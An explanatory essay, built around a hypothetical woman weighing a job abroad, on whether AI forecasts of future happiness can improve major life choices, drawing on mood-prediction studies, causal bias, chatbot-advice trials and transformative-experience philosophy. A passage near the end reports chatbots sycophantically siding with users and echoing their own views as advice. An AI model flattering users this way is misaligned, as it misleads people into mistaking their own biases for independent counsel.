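Phones can collect data without asking the user anything. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used records of sleep, movement and phone use from 215 students at Dartmouth College. Its models used one week of behaviour to predict which of four levels of anxiety and depression symptoms a student would report at the end of the next week. The best model scored 0.58 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, weights the four levels equally and has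 a maximum of 1. A model that always predicted "normal" would be right 62% of the time but score only 0.19. Language models generally did worse than methods built for numerical data. Including the student's identity in the input raised some scores by more than 0.3, so those predictions depended heavily on information specific to the person.

Other studies also favour models fitted to the individual. Northeastern University's *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (2026) describes a pilot by Joshua Curtiss in which 34 people with an emotional disorder rated four emotions five times a day for two weeks. Models fitted to each person predicted these emotions about one day ahead more accurately than the whole group's average did. The average is a weak comparison because it contains nothing specific to the person. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* tested combinations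 of surveys, phone data and social networks. The best combination differed between participants, and using all the sources was best for only five of them.

Forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. Engels (2026), in *Back to the Basics*, found that simple baselines beat sophisticated models over longer horizons. One reason forecasts get worse, according to Curtiss, is that nobody can predict whether a person will get bad news from a doctor two months from now, and better software cannot change that. He thinks forecasting one or two weeks ahead is a realistic aim. Mara is asking about years, but she wants to know her average mood over that time, which chance events affect less than her mood on a particular day.

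### Person against model

None of these accuracy figures shows that a system beats the person, because the researchers didn't ask the participants to make the same forecasts. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, people predicted their mood for the next day, and they were much better at predicting their usual mood than changes from it. For every point by which someone expected to feel more positive than usual, they felt only about 0.3 points more positive. But people whose forecasts were on average one point higher than other people's had average moods 0.8 to 0.9 points higher. In *Biased Affective Forecasting*, the correlation between predicted and actual mood among 85 young people was 0.45 for positive feelings and 0.43 for negative ones. These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.675 from the diary contest, which scored changes in mood that are partly predictable from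 the last rating alone.

The few direct comparisons use a Kalman filter, a standard formula for tracking something that changes over time. Each time the person rates their mood, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new rating. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy Across Different Interval Lengths and Affective Valences* (Liepelt, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Takano and Ehring in which people made larger errors than the filter when predicting their mood one to two hours ahead. The participants relied heavily on how they felt at the time, which is the projection bias again. In forecasts a minute or two ahead, the filter was clearly more accurate only for negative feelings.

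Liepelt tried to repeat part of this with 30 students, who predicted three and six hours ahead, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the filter. But this was a bachelor's thesis, and its figures are hard to reconcile. The average error was 12 points out of 100 for the students and 23 for the filter, yet the statistical test showed almost no difference. Liepelt does point out a real weakness of such formulas, which is that they use only past ratings, while a student can take into account that they are about to meet a good friend.

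A simple formula can predict people's feelings over a few hours as well as they can themselves, and sometimes better. None of these comparisons covers a major life choice such as emigrating, changing career or having a child. Software that predicts what treatment an unconscious patient would want may come closest in stakes, but it predicts a preference, not a feeling.

Tests of newer language models don't fill the gap. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had ten models rate how monetary gains and losses would feel. The ratings were systematic, but the study calls them unreliable stand-ins for people's own forecasts where they depart from the human pattern. It suggests that a model might overrate how good a gain feels because people write more positively than they feel and because developers train models towards agreeable answers. An assistant with this bias would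 oversell Mara's pay rise.

### Predicting happiness is not predicting the effect of a choice

Even a perfect prediction of how happy people are would not settle Mara's question. She wants to know how much moving would change her life satisfaction. Let Y(a) be her life satisfaction if she goes and Y(b) her life satisfaction if she stays, and let x be everything the assistant knows about her. The assistant needs

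E[Y(a) − Y(b) | x]

which is the average difference between going and staying for people who share her profile. Nobody can read this off a survey, because each person either goes or stays. Researchers see one of the two values and never the other.

A model trained on survey data will compare people who went with similar people who stayed. That comparison mixes two things:

E[Y | went, x] − E[Y | stayed, x] = E[Y(a) − Y(b) | went, x] + (E[Y(b) | went, x] − E[Y(b) | stayed, x])

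The first term on the right is the effect of moving on those who moved. The term in brackets is the self-selection bias, which is how much the two groups would have differed if everyone had stayed at home. It is zero only if the groups would have been equally satisfied there.

Suppose half the people with Mara's profile take a job abroad, mostly because they are restless at home.

| People with Mara's profile | Life satisfaction at home | Life satisfaction abroad | Effect of moving |
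|---|---|---|---|
| Those who went | 6.9 (nobody observes this) | 7.6 | +0.7 |
| Those who stayed | 7.7 | 7.6 (nobody observes this) | −0.1 |
| Average | 7.3 | 7.6 | +0.3 |

On average, moving would raise life satisfaction by 0.3. But the model has data only on the average satisfaction of those who moved, 7.6, and those who stayed, 7.7, so it estimates that moving lowers life satisfaction by 0.1. It predicts both groups' feelings perfectly and still recommends the wrong option. The opposite bias can arise if unhappy emigrants tend to come home, because a survey of people living abroad will miss them and make emigration look better than it is.

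More data reduces the bias only if it shows why people moved. If the assistant knew from Mara's messages that she was restless, it could compare her with restless people who stayed. Following the same people over time also helps, but a change that follows a move may come from whatever prompted the move, such as a divorce. Oparina and colleagues predicted changes in wellbeing from one survey to the next, and machine learning moderately improved the predictions. They describe their analysis as correlational and name causal work as the natural next step. The cleanest evidence comes from random selection, such as a visa lottery. Winners and losers are alike on average before the draw, so a later difference between them is due to winning.

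Asking a language model "what if?" does not solve the problem. Powdthavee tested this with 2,000 real profiles, changing each person's income to each of ten positions and keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5's average prediction rose strongly with income. That shows how the model responds to a number in a profile, and it may only be repeating the pattern in surveys, where richer people also differ in health, work and much else. If Mara's raise moved her up two steps on the income ladder, the survey pattern would suggest a gain of 0.43 points, and the six models' patterns a gain of between 0.48 and 0.57. Any of these figures would be enough to decide a close choice, but none is an estimate of what a raise would do for her. Powdthavee also cites research in which models that imitated survey data realistically were hardly any better at predicting the effects of real interventions.

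Holding everything else in the profile fixed creates a further problem when predicting the effects of a move. Relationships are among the strongest predictors of life satisfaction in the survey models, and moving abroad would disrupt most of Mara's. If the assistant changes the country and salary in her profile but keeps "sees friends every week", its prediction leaves out the loneliness she is worried about.

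### How often would the assistant be right?

Suppose that Mara is typical of her profile: her life satisfaction would really be 7.6 abroad and 7.3 at home. Going is better by 0.3 points. The assistant's predicted difference is 0.3 plus an error, and it names the better option whenever the total is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution that is centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, the chance of that is

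P(correct) = Φ(0.3 / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With σ at 1.5, the assistant is right 58% of the time. With σ at 0.6, it is right 69% of the time. A coin would be right 50% of the time.

Nobody can measure σ directly for a choice like this, since one of the two outcomes never happens, but the survey results allow a rough estimate. The regression's average miss of 1.37 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 for the error in a single prediction, part of which comes from noise in people's answers. If the errors for home and abroad were unrelated, the error in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. In practice the errors would be partly shared. If the assistant underestimates how cheerful Mara is, it does so for both options, and the mistake cancels in the difference. The two errors would need a correlation of about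 0.6 to bring σ down to 1.5, and about 0.94 to bring σ down to 0.6. Errors about a particular country don't cancel, because they affect only one option, and the language models in the 64-country test made large errors of this kind.

Self-selection adds a bias that extra precision cannot correct. The table includes the bias from the example above, which shifts the average predicted difference from +0.3 to −0.1.

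| Standard deviation of the error (σ) | Right, if there is no bias | Right, with the self-selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 55% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 37% |

In the last column, the assistant does worse as it gets more precise, because it gets closer to the wrong answer. Its developers might not notice, since its predictions of people's life satisfaction would steadily improve on a standard accuracy test.

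An assistant is more likely to pick the better option when the gap between the options is larger. If one option were 1.5 points better, an unbiased assistant with σ at 1.5 would pick it 84% of the time. When the gap is 0.3, a wrong answer leaves Mara 0.3 points worse off, which she might not notice. The assistant could reasonably have told her that the options were too close to call, which would have been more accurate than its unqualified answer of "staying".

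The assistant's 58% success rate also has to be compared with Mara's own, which nobody knows. Hers could be as good, since people often rank their options correctly even when they exaggerate the differences. But the assistant can be useful without predicting better than she does. If her forecast and the assistant's each had an error of 1.5, and the errors were unrelated, the average of the two forecasts would be right 61% of the time. She would get this small gain only if she kept her own forecast and treated the assistant's as a second opinion. Trials of advice can show whether people do that, and whether they end up better off.

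## Would people be better off if they followed such forecasts?

The argument that Mara would be better off with a forecast has five premises:

1. People choose partly by how they expect each option to make them feel.
2. Their expectations are wrong in predictable ways, and some of these errors change their choices.
3. A system can judge the difference between the options with less error than they can.
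4. People will use the system's forecast if they get one.
5. They lose nothing of greater value by using it.

There is fairly good evidence that people choose based on how they expect to feel, as the medical students did when they ranked their residencies, and that they make predictable errors. There is much less evidence that a system would do better on a choice as big as emigrating.

### Choice engines

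Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, bases his case for AI "choice engines" on "internalities", the harms that people do to their future selves. Someone who buys a cheap fridge that wastes electricity, for example, saves money now but pays higher bills later. Sunstein attributes such harms to poor information and decision-making biases. He argues that a choice engine could correct for both, and so save people money or time or protect their health and safety. Mara would harm her future self in this way if she turned the post down because she dreaded a few lonely months, and so missed the years she would have enjoyed after them.

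The argument depends on personalisation, because the same nudge can help one person and annoy another. Sunstein (2024) gives the example of home energy reports, which tell households about their energy use and are meant to save them money. Some people would pay not to receive them. Sending the reports only to people who want them and would benefit could produce significant gains in welfare, but this requires predicting how each household will react.

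To the worry that people would lose something more valuable, their autonomy, Sunstein (2025) replies in *Brave New World?* that choice engines can preserve it while correcting errors, and insists that people keep a high degree of freedom to choose otherwise. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* connects this to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because people usually know their own situation best. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that AI undermines this defence because its judgements are better than the chooser's, and that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. More accurate forecasts would not answer that objection.

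Sunstein's examples are mostly about money, health, safety and time, where people largely agree on what counts as an improvement. That agreement lets researchers test advice without waiting a lifetime. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking one of three AI models for advice on spending and investing. The researchers simulated people following that advice from age 22 to 89 and compared the results with a model of good financial decisions. Nobody has a similar benchmark for Mara's choice. Her assistant would have to predict her feelings and use a measure of wellbeing that she accepts.

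### The coin-toss study

The best evidence that people misjudge major decisions in a consistent direction comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people who were struggling with a decision toss a virtual coin. Heads meant they should make the change they were considering, and tails meant they should leave things as they were. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), he recruited them through a post on his website, and their decisions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour.

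Visitors tossed the coin more than 20,000 times. Those who got heads were about 25% more likely to make the change than those who got tails. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people who got heads were happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision than those who got tails. The toss changed only some people's choices. If it affected happiness only by changing what people did, its effect on those people must have been several times larger than the average difference between the two groups.

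*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) explains that this is surprising because, in the conventional theory of choice, people who can't decide between two options should on average be equally happy with either. If those who changed ended up happier, undecided people had been underrating change. Levitt's rule of thumb is to choose the change whenever you can't decide.

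The coin had no information about anyone, so its success supports the premise that people make predictable errors, but not the premise that a system can judge an individual's options better. Mara could also follow the rule of thumb instead of her assistant. Because she is undecided, the rule favors going, while the assistant advises staying. To be worth consulting, the assistant has to outperform both the rule and Mara's own judgment.

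The experiment has two selection problems. First, everyone in it was undecided and willing to let a coin influence them. Many may have had good reasons to leave and only needed a push, so the result may not apply to someone like Mara, who likes her job. Second, people who obeyed the coin and were delighted with the result may have been more willing to answer the follow-up survey than people who obeyed it and were miserable. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the groups would no longer be alike, even though a coin toss had assigned them.

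People who made a change may also have been happier partly because their decision was final. Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like a print more when they couldn't exchange it. Similarly, people who quit a job usually can't return to it, and may adjust to their decision better than people who stay and can still quit later.

### How much is a better forecast worth?

Suppose again that Mara's life satisfaction would be 0.3 points higher abroad. With an error of 1.5 in her own forecast, she picks the better option 58% of the time, while an unbiased assistant with an error of 0.6 picks it 69% of the time. If she always follows the assistant, her average gain is

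(0.69 − 0.58) × 0.3 ≈ 0.03 points

on a scale from 0 to 10. That is tiny, even though an error of 0.6 is optimistic for any system available now.

The gain is larger when more is at stake or when Mara's own forecast is biased. Suppose she underrates change, as many of Levitt's volunteers did, and this lowers her predicted advantage of going by one point. The table compares her with the same assistant.

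| True advantage of going | Mara right, no bias | Mara right, with bias | Assistant right | Average gain, no bias | Average gain, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 58% | 32% | 69% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 points | 84% | 63% | 99% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 3 points | 98% | 91% | almost 100% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Advice helps little when the options are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one makes little difference. It also helps less when one option is far better, because Mara would probably see that for herself. The assistant helps most when the difference is moderate, especially if Mara's forecast is biased and its own isn't. When the options differ by 0.3 points, such a bias more than triples the gain from advice.

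A defender of guidance could reply that forecasts cost very little to produce, and that a gain of 0.03 points for each of ten million people adds up to 300,000 points. But an assistant that had learned from self-selected emigrants, as in the earlier example, would be right only 43% of the time, and Mara would lose about 0.04 points on average by following it instead of her own judgment. Such losses could also add up, because one company's model might make the same mistake for all ten million users, whereas the mistakes they made on their own would at least partly cancel out.

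### The UK trial of personal advice

No published trial appears to have given people explicit forecasts of how they would feel after a major life choice and then checked how they felt. The closest evidence comes from trials of ordinary chatbot advice, which can show whether people follow the advice and whether they feel better afterwards. These trials can't show whether an accurate forecast would help, because a chatbot can give good or bad advice without predicting anyone's feelings.

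The largest of these trials is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 2,302 people who talked to GPT-4o. In August 2026 the team released a larger version with 6,474 UK adults and two more models. 山下 (2026) summarises this version for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*.

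The participants answered questions about their mood and wellbeing, then talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete, actionable advice, and whether the chatbot could see the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked about their hobbies and interests. Everyone answered the wellbeing questions again straight afterwards and two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

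| | 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% |
| Followed advice from a chat about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Lasting wellbeing gain compared with the hobby chat | None found | None found |

In the 2026 version, more than 65% of people followed the advice even when it could have serious consequences for their lives. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, breaks the results down by topic, though all its figures are somewhat lower. In its breakdown, people followed health advice most often (70.9%) and career advice least often (61.4%).

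These figures are self-reported, and participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. More than half of the people who talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so much of the advice people followed had little to do with serious problems. Still, the trial supports the premise that people will use a system's forecast if they get one. If Mara is like the participants, her assistant's answer may well influence what she does.

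The wellbeing results are less encouraging. In the 2026 version, people felt better right after either kind of conversation, but those who had discussed a problem felt less good than those who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, wellbeing in both groups had returned to its starting level with all three models. The trial doesn't show that either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to a chatbot.

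In the 2025 version, the researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and depression, into one wellbeing score. At the follow-up, the advice groups' change in score was 0.02 lower than the control group's, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, and life satisfaction has one of about 2 points, the top of that range corresponds to a gain of about 0.08 points on the life satisfaction scale. The trial therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out the 0.03-point gain in Mara's calculation. A simple comparison of two groups would need more than 50,000 people in each to detect a gain that small reliably.

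The trial also doesn't show that following advice is useless. By the follow-up, people who followed the chatbot's advice on a problem had gained 0.11 more on the wellbeing score than those who had not. People who followed advice from the hobby chat showed a similar advantage. Luettgau and colleagues warn that this may have nothing to do with the advice, since people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. But even if following advice caused the whole 0.11 difference, the expected difference between the advice groups and the control group would be only about 0.02 (0.16 × 0.11), because the share of people who followed advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups. The trial was too small to distinguish 0.02 from zero.

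The effects on some people may also have been larger than the average. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the clinical range or got reliably worse, but the rates were similar in every condition. The trial also filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. In the 2026 version, 1.13% of participants would have seen at least one such reply without the filter, so the results may not hold for chatbots that lack one.

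People can rate advice highly even if it brings no lasting benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, without knowing which replies came from people and which from a model. They ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when they judged long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on most measures. But the raters were predicting what would help, and in the UK trial GPT-4o's advice produced no detectable lasting benefit. The two studies covered different problems, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

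### Does it help if the system knows the person?

An assistant with a year of Mara's mood records should have an advantage over a chatbot that knows nothing about her. The UK trial partly supports this. In the 2025 version, 77.7% of people followed the advice when the chatbot could see their personal data, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't. Their wellbeing score at the follow-up, relative to their starting score, was also 0.05 higher than the other group's. No other setting reliably changed either result.

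People who got personalised advice were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies. The researchers think the personal data probably only offset the bad effect of dwelling on a problem. They also suggest that a system with a longer memory might influence people more, since theirs had only questionnaire answers and demographic details.

Personalisation can also make people less willing to take advice at first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot used a summary of a long questionnaire about them, another's used summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third's was not personalised. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. *Tailored to you* suggests that a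 chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know people too soon. But on the first day the second group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to use, so the effect may have come from its instructions to personalise rather than from any personal data.

Over the five days, people in all three groups became more inclined to take the advice, and this inclination rose faster with the questionnaire-based chatbot than with the unpersonalised one. People also came to see all the chatbots as more competent and useful, and felt closer to them. The study lasted only five days, so they had little chance to find out whether the advice worked. If Mara uses her assistant every day, she too may come to trust it because it is familiar, even if it has no record of correct forecasts. Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether people's relationships or wellbeing improved.

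### Advice that changes minds

The experiment in which people talked to avatars of their older selves comes closer to a forecast of feeling. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. A control group thought over a decision between two options as they normally would. Of the other four groups, one met an avatar who had taken the first option, one met an avatar who had taken the second, and one met both. The last group met both and a third avatar, who had taken an option devised by the system. The avatars described how satisfied they were with their lives, how they felt from day to day and what gave their lives meaning.

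Among people who met only the avatar for the first option, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. The results were clearer when people met both avatars: 34.2% switched from one option to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group.

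The researchers designed every avatar to describe a life that turned out well. People tended to move towards whichever option an avatar represented, so its influence can't have come from information about which option was better. Mara might choose to go abroad or stay at home depending on which life her avatar described.

The system's own suggestions may have been more useful. When it added a third option, 20% of people chose it, while only 2.7% of the control group chose something other than their original two. Someone torn between medicine and engineering, for example, might hear from a version of themselves who became a professor of bioengineering. Mara's assistant might suggest that she ask for a six-month trial abroad, which could help her without any forecast of her feelings.

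The avatars had no clear advantage over ordinary thinking in making people feel less conflicted or more in control of their decision. The study did not measure whether people later acted on their new choice or were happier for it.

Another trial found that talking to an AI can weaken people's commitment to their career plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses data from the experiment, in which Soh and colleagues asked students, and then a national online sample, to spend four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Weaker commitment could help people whose plans are poor, but it might also lead people to abandon good ones. Researchers would have to follow the participants' careers for much longer than a few weeks to find out which was more common.

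Advice can impress people without visibly changing their decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told people they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, people talked to GPT-5.5, talked to another participant or got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including some who acted as advisers. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest reduction from AI advice.

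The advice itself may explain why. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it adapted to the other person, and the amounts it did suggest averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. This fits other evidence that chatbots tend to agree with the people they advise. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that 11 models took the user's side 49% more often than people did.

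A high rate of following advice can overstate the advice's influence. If people are mostly advised to do what they already planned, they will report following the advice without having changed anything. Mara's assistant has read her messages. If she has been telling friends she would rather not leave, its answer may repeat her own forecast, including her exaggerated fear of loneliness, and she may mistake it for a second opinion.

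## Can anyone forecast a choice that will change who you are?

Better data might one day make Mara's assistant right most of the time, but some philosophers argue that this would still not be enough for certain choices. In a transformative choice, a person cannot know beforehand what it will be like to live with the outcome, and the outcome may change what they value. The standard example is becoming a parent, and Bloom and Paul (2022), in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, add emigrating and going to war.

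### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul made these choices a subject of wide debate with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a childless couple deciding whether to have a child. They imagine life with and without a child and choose whichever seems better, as most people would advise.

Decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, turns this into a sum. For each option a, multiply the value v of every possible outcome o by its probability p, and add up the results:

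EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

The rational choice is the option with the highest total, and rough numbers are enough. Paul argues that the couple cannot give even a rough value to having a child. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary first sees something red, she cannot know what red looks like. She also cannot know whether seeing it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, so she has no basis for putting a value on leaving the room. According to Paul, people without children are in Mary's position. Nothing they have done is enough like having a child of their own, so they could guess its value correctly only by luck.

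This differs from not knowing the odds. Someone who doesn't know the odds can still choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they know how bad each outcome would be. A person who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes without knowing how good or bad either would be. The couple can't decide using only what they do know, such as the cost, because the unknown part might outweigh it. Deciding to stay childless on the same basis is no more rational, since it means comparing a familiar life with the same unknown.

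The second half of the argument is that having a child can change what a person values. Someone who loves parties may come to prefer evenings at home. Even if the couple could foresee this, they would have to decide whether to judge parenthood by their current values or by the ones they would acquire, and decision theory has no rule for that. Mara has the same problem if five years abroad would make her care more about her work and less about living near her family.

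One objection is that people know more than Mary does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that bringing up a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that parenthood may not be transformative for such a person, because the transforming experience came earlier. Her reply is consistent, but it means that the same choice can be transformative for one person and not for another. If Mara spent a year abroad as a student, her choice may be an ordinary one with a lot of uncertainty.

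Transformative choices may not be especially hard to forecast. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. Paul's claim about knowledge from the inside could still be true, because a person can correctly predict that they will rate parenthood 7 out of 10 and have little idea what being a parent would be like.

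### Asking people who have been through it

If the couple can't imagine parenthood, they could ask parents, which is surrogation again. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but can't describe it. It still seems rational to look.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to fit such evidence into the sum. The would-be parent treats the value of parenthood as one more unknown fact about the world and assigns probabilities to it. Suppose 70% of parents in a large random survey value parenthood highly and 30% don't. With no other evidence, she can be 70% confident that she will value it highly. If a high value is 8, a low one is 3 and her childless life is worth 6, parenthood has an expected value of

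0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

and she should choose it. She never had to imagine what it would be like.

Paul first answers that this procedure can make people's own feelings irrelevant. Many of the studies she cites found that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, though she notes that the findings are mixed. If Sally follows the averages, she must stay childless, even if she has always believed that a child would make her happy. If parents were more satisfied on average, Anne, who has always expected parenthood to make her miserable, would have to have a child. Paul thinks it would be bizarre for either woman to decide this way.

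They are bizarre, but the problem may be the averages, which combine people who longed for children with people who dreaded them. Self-selection can also distort the averages, as it did for emigrants. If longing for a child predicts enjoying one, a good forecast for Sally would take her longing into account. Paul wrote in 2015 that nobody had evidence that detailed, and suspected that more of it would help only to a limited extent.

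Her deeper objection is that relying on other people's reports alienates the chooser from the choice. She wants people to choose authentically, by assessing their preferences from their own point of view. According to Pettigrew, she compares following the statistics to obeying a moral code one doesn't share. Pettigrew replies that people consult the survey to find out about themselves. If the would-be parent learned that everyone surveyed had very different tastes from hers in everything else, she would stop relying on it, while someone who was merely obeying the majority would have no reason to stop. This seems right about the unknown value, just as Mara isn't alienated from her own body when she takes a medicine because it worked for other people.

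The reply works less well when a choice changes a person's values. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) asks readers to imagine that everyone who has a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards. An accurate forecast of contentment would be a poor reason to have one, because the operation produces the contentment by changing the person who judges it. Bloom and Paul describe a milder case that resembles Mara's. An economist with a job offer in another city could ask an AI which job people like her have enjoyed most. The AI might be right that she would be happier if she moved, but if it predicts only happiness, she cannot tell whether the new life would satisfy her current preferences or replace them.

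Bloom and Paul disagree about how much this matters. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable using such an AI as long as they made the final decision, and that a system able to predict happiness could also predict meaning and purpose. He notes that people come to prefer what they chose even when the choice was trivial, so this preference doesn't show that big decisions need special treatment. Both think that whether people want authenticity in Paul's sense is an empirical question. In an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people had to choose between a romantic partner who was the better match on paper and one who felt right. They leaned strongly towards the one who felt right, and saw the decision as involving authenticity. This is evidence of what people like, though it leaves open whether they choose well.

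Paul writes that if research can show what makes people happiest, they should listen to it. But she thinks someone facing such a choice should instead ask whether they want to discover the new life and the person they would become in it. As Villiger (2024) reports, critics object that this question doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. It would help Mara only if staying at home counted as keeping her present life.

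### Predicting what a patient would want

Medicine has the most developed proposal for predicting a particular person's values. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to guess which treatment the patient would choose. About a decade ago, Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate the answer from the preferences of similar patients. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version that would also learn from the patient's own e-mails, blog posts and social media, to inform the people who decide for the patient. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger 2026) describes the proposal and how others have extended it. Some writers suggest that conscious patients could consult the predictor when they are unsure. Schwan (2024) goes further, suggesting it might "help justify overruling a capacitated [competent] patient's decision" if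 the decision conflicts strongly enough with the patient's deeper commitments.

Schwan's suggestion needs much stronger evidence than the original proposal. A predictor for an unconscious patient only has to improve on a relative's guess, but a predictor for a competent patient has to be more reliable than what the patient says now, after hearing about the options. Suppose a man wrote for years that he would never want to live with a severe disability, but after an accident he accepts treatment that will leave him with one. His choice conflicts with his old messages, but the conflict alone doesn't show whether he is making a mistake or has changed his mind. If the accident has transformed him, his old messages are the wrong evidence of what he wants now.

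His uncertainty about the life ahead isn't a reason to overrule him either. BMJ's *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025) points out that informed consent requires people to understand the relevant clinical information and weigh it voluntarily, and has never required them to know who they will become. A predictor could still be useful if a doctor used it to start a conversation, for instance by asking the man why his view had changed.

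### Would a better AI solve the problem?

Villiger (2026) argues that no AI could make a transformative choice rational. He assumes an AI that has no biases, draws the right conclusions from any existing data, and has users who know roughly how accurate it is. His objections are therefore meant to hold however much the technology improves.

Villiger begins with the problem of comparing different people's data. A utility scale shows how a person's options compare, but its zero and unit size are arbitrary. If u describes Mara's values, so does ku + c for any positive k and any c. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, but people can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because they know where water freezes and boils on both. A system would need two such reference points to convert an emigrant's utilities into Mara's, and he thinks there are none. The system could instead use ratings, such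 as from 1 for "extremely unliked" to 7 for "extremely liked". But the steps may not be equal, people may understand the words differently, and liking something is only part of valuing it.

Each emigrant can compare life abroad with life at home on their own scale, which weakens this objection. Changing the scale multiplies the difference by k, which is positive, so it can't turn a gain into a loss. A system could therefore learn that 70% of people like Mara were better off after moving. Without anchors, it could not learn whether the other 30% lost more than the 70% gained, and the answer could reverse its advice. Emigrating may also change the standards people use to rate their lives, so an 8 abroad may not mean the same as an 8 at home.

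Villiger's second objection is that a forecast based on personal data is less personal than it seems. If someone watches a lot of baby videos, a system can't tell from that alone how she would value parenthood. It also needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more. That generalisation comes from other people, and her data only place her in a narrower group of them. The system could instead use a pattern from her own past, such as that she tends to enjoy whatever she has written about most warmly. But that pattern comes from choices she understood, and there is no good reason to trust it for one she can't understand. Either way, the forecast isn't based on her own values about parenthood.

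This is a convincing description of how such systems work, but medical prognoses also generalise from other patients, and people don't reject them for that reason. Villiger considers the reply that only accuracy matters, and grants for the sake of argument that the forecast is accurate. The forecast would still not include a reason for the predicted feeling. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Mara would rate her life abroad at 8. She should believe it, wherever the data came from. But she can't tell from the number whether she would be happy because the work is as good as she hopes or because she had stopped minding how rarely she saw her parents. She might welcome the first and dread the second. An accurate forecast is enough if she only wants to know how satisfied she will be, but to decide whether that satisfaction is worth what she gives up, she also needs to know where it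 comes from.

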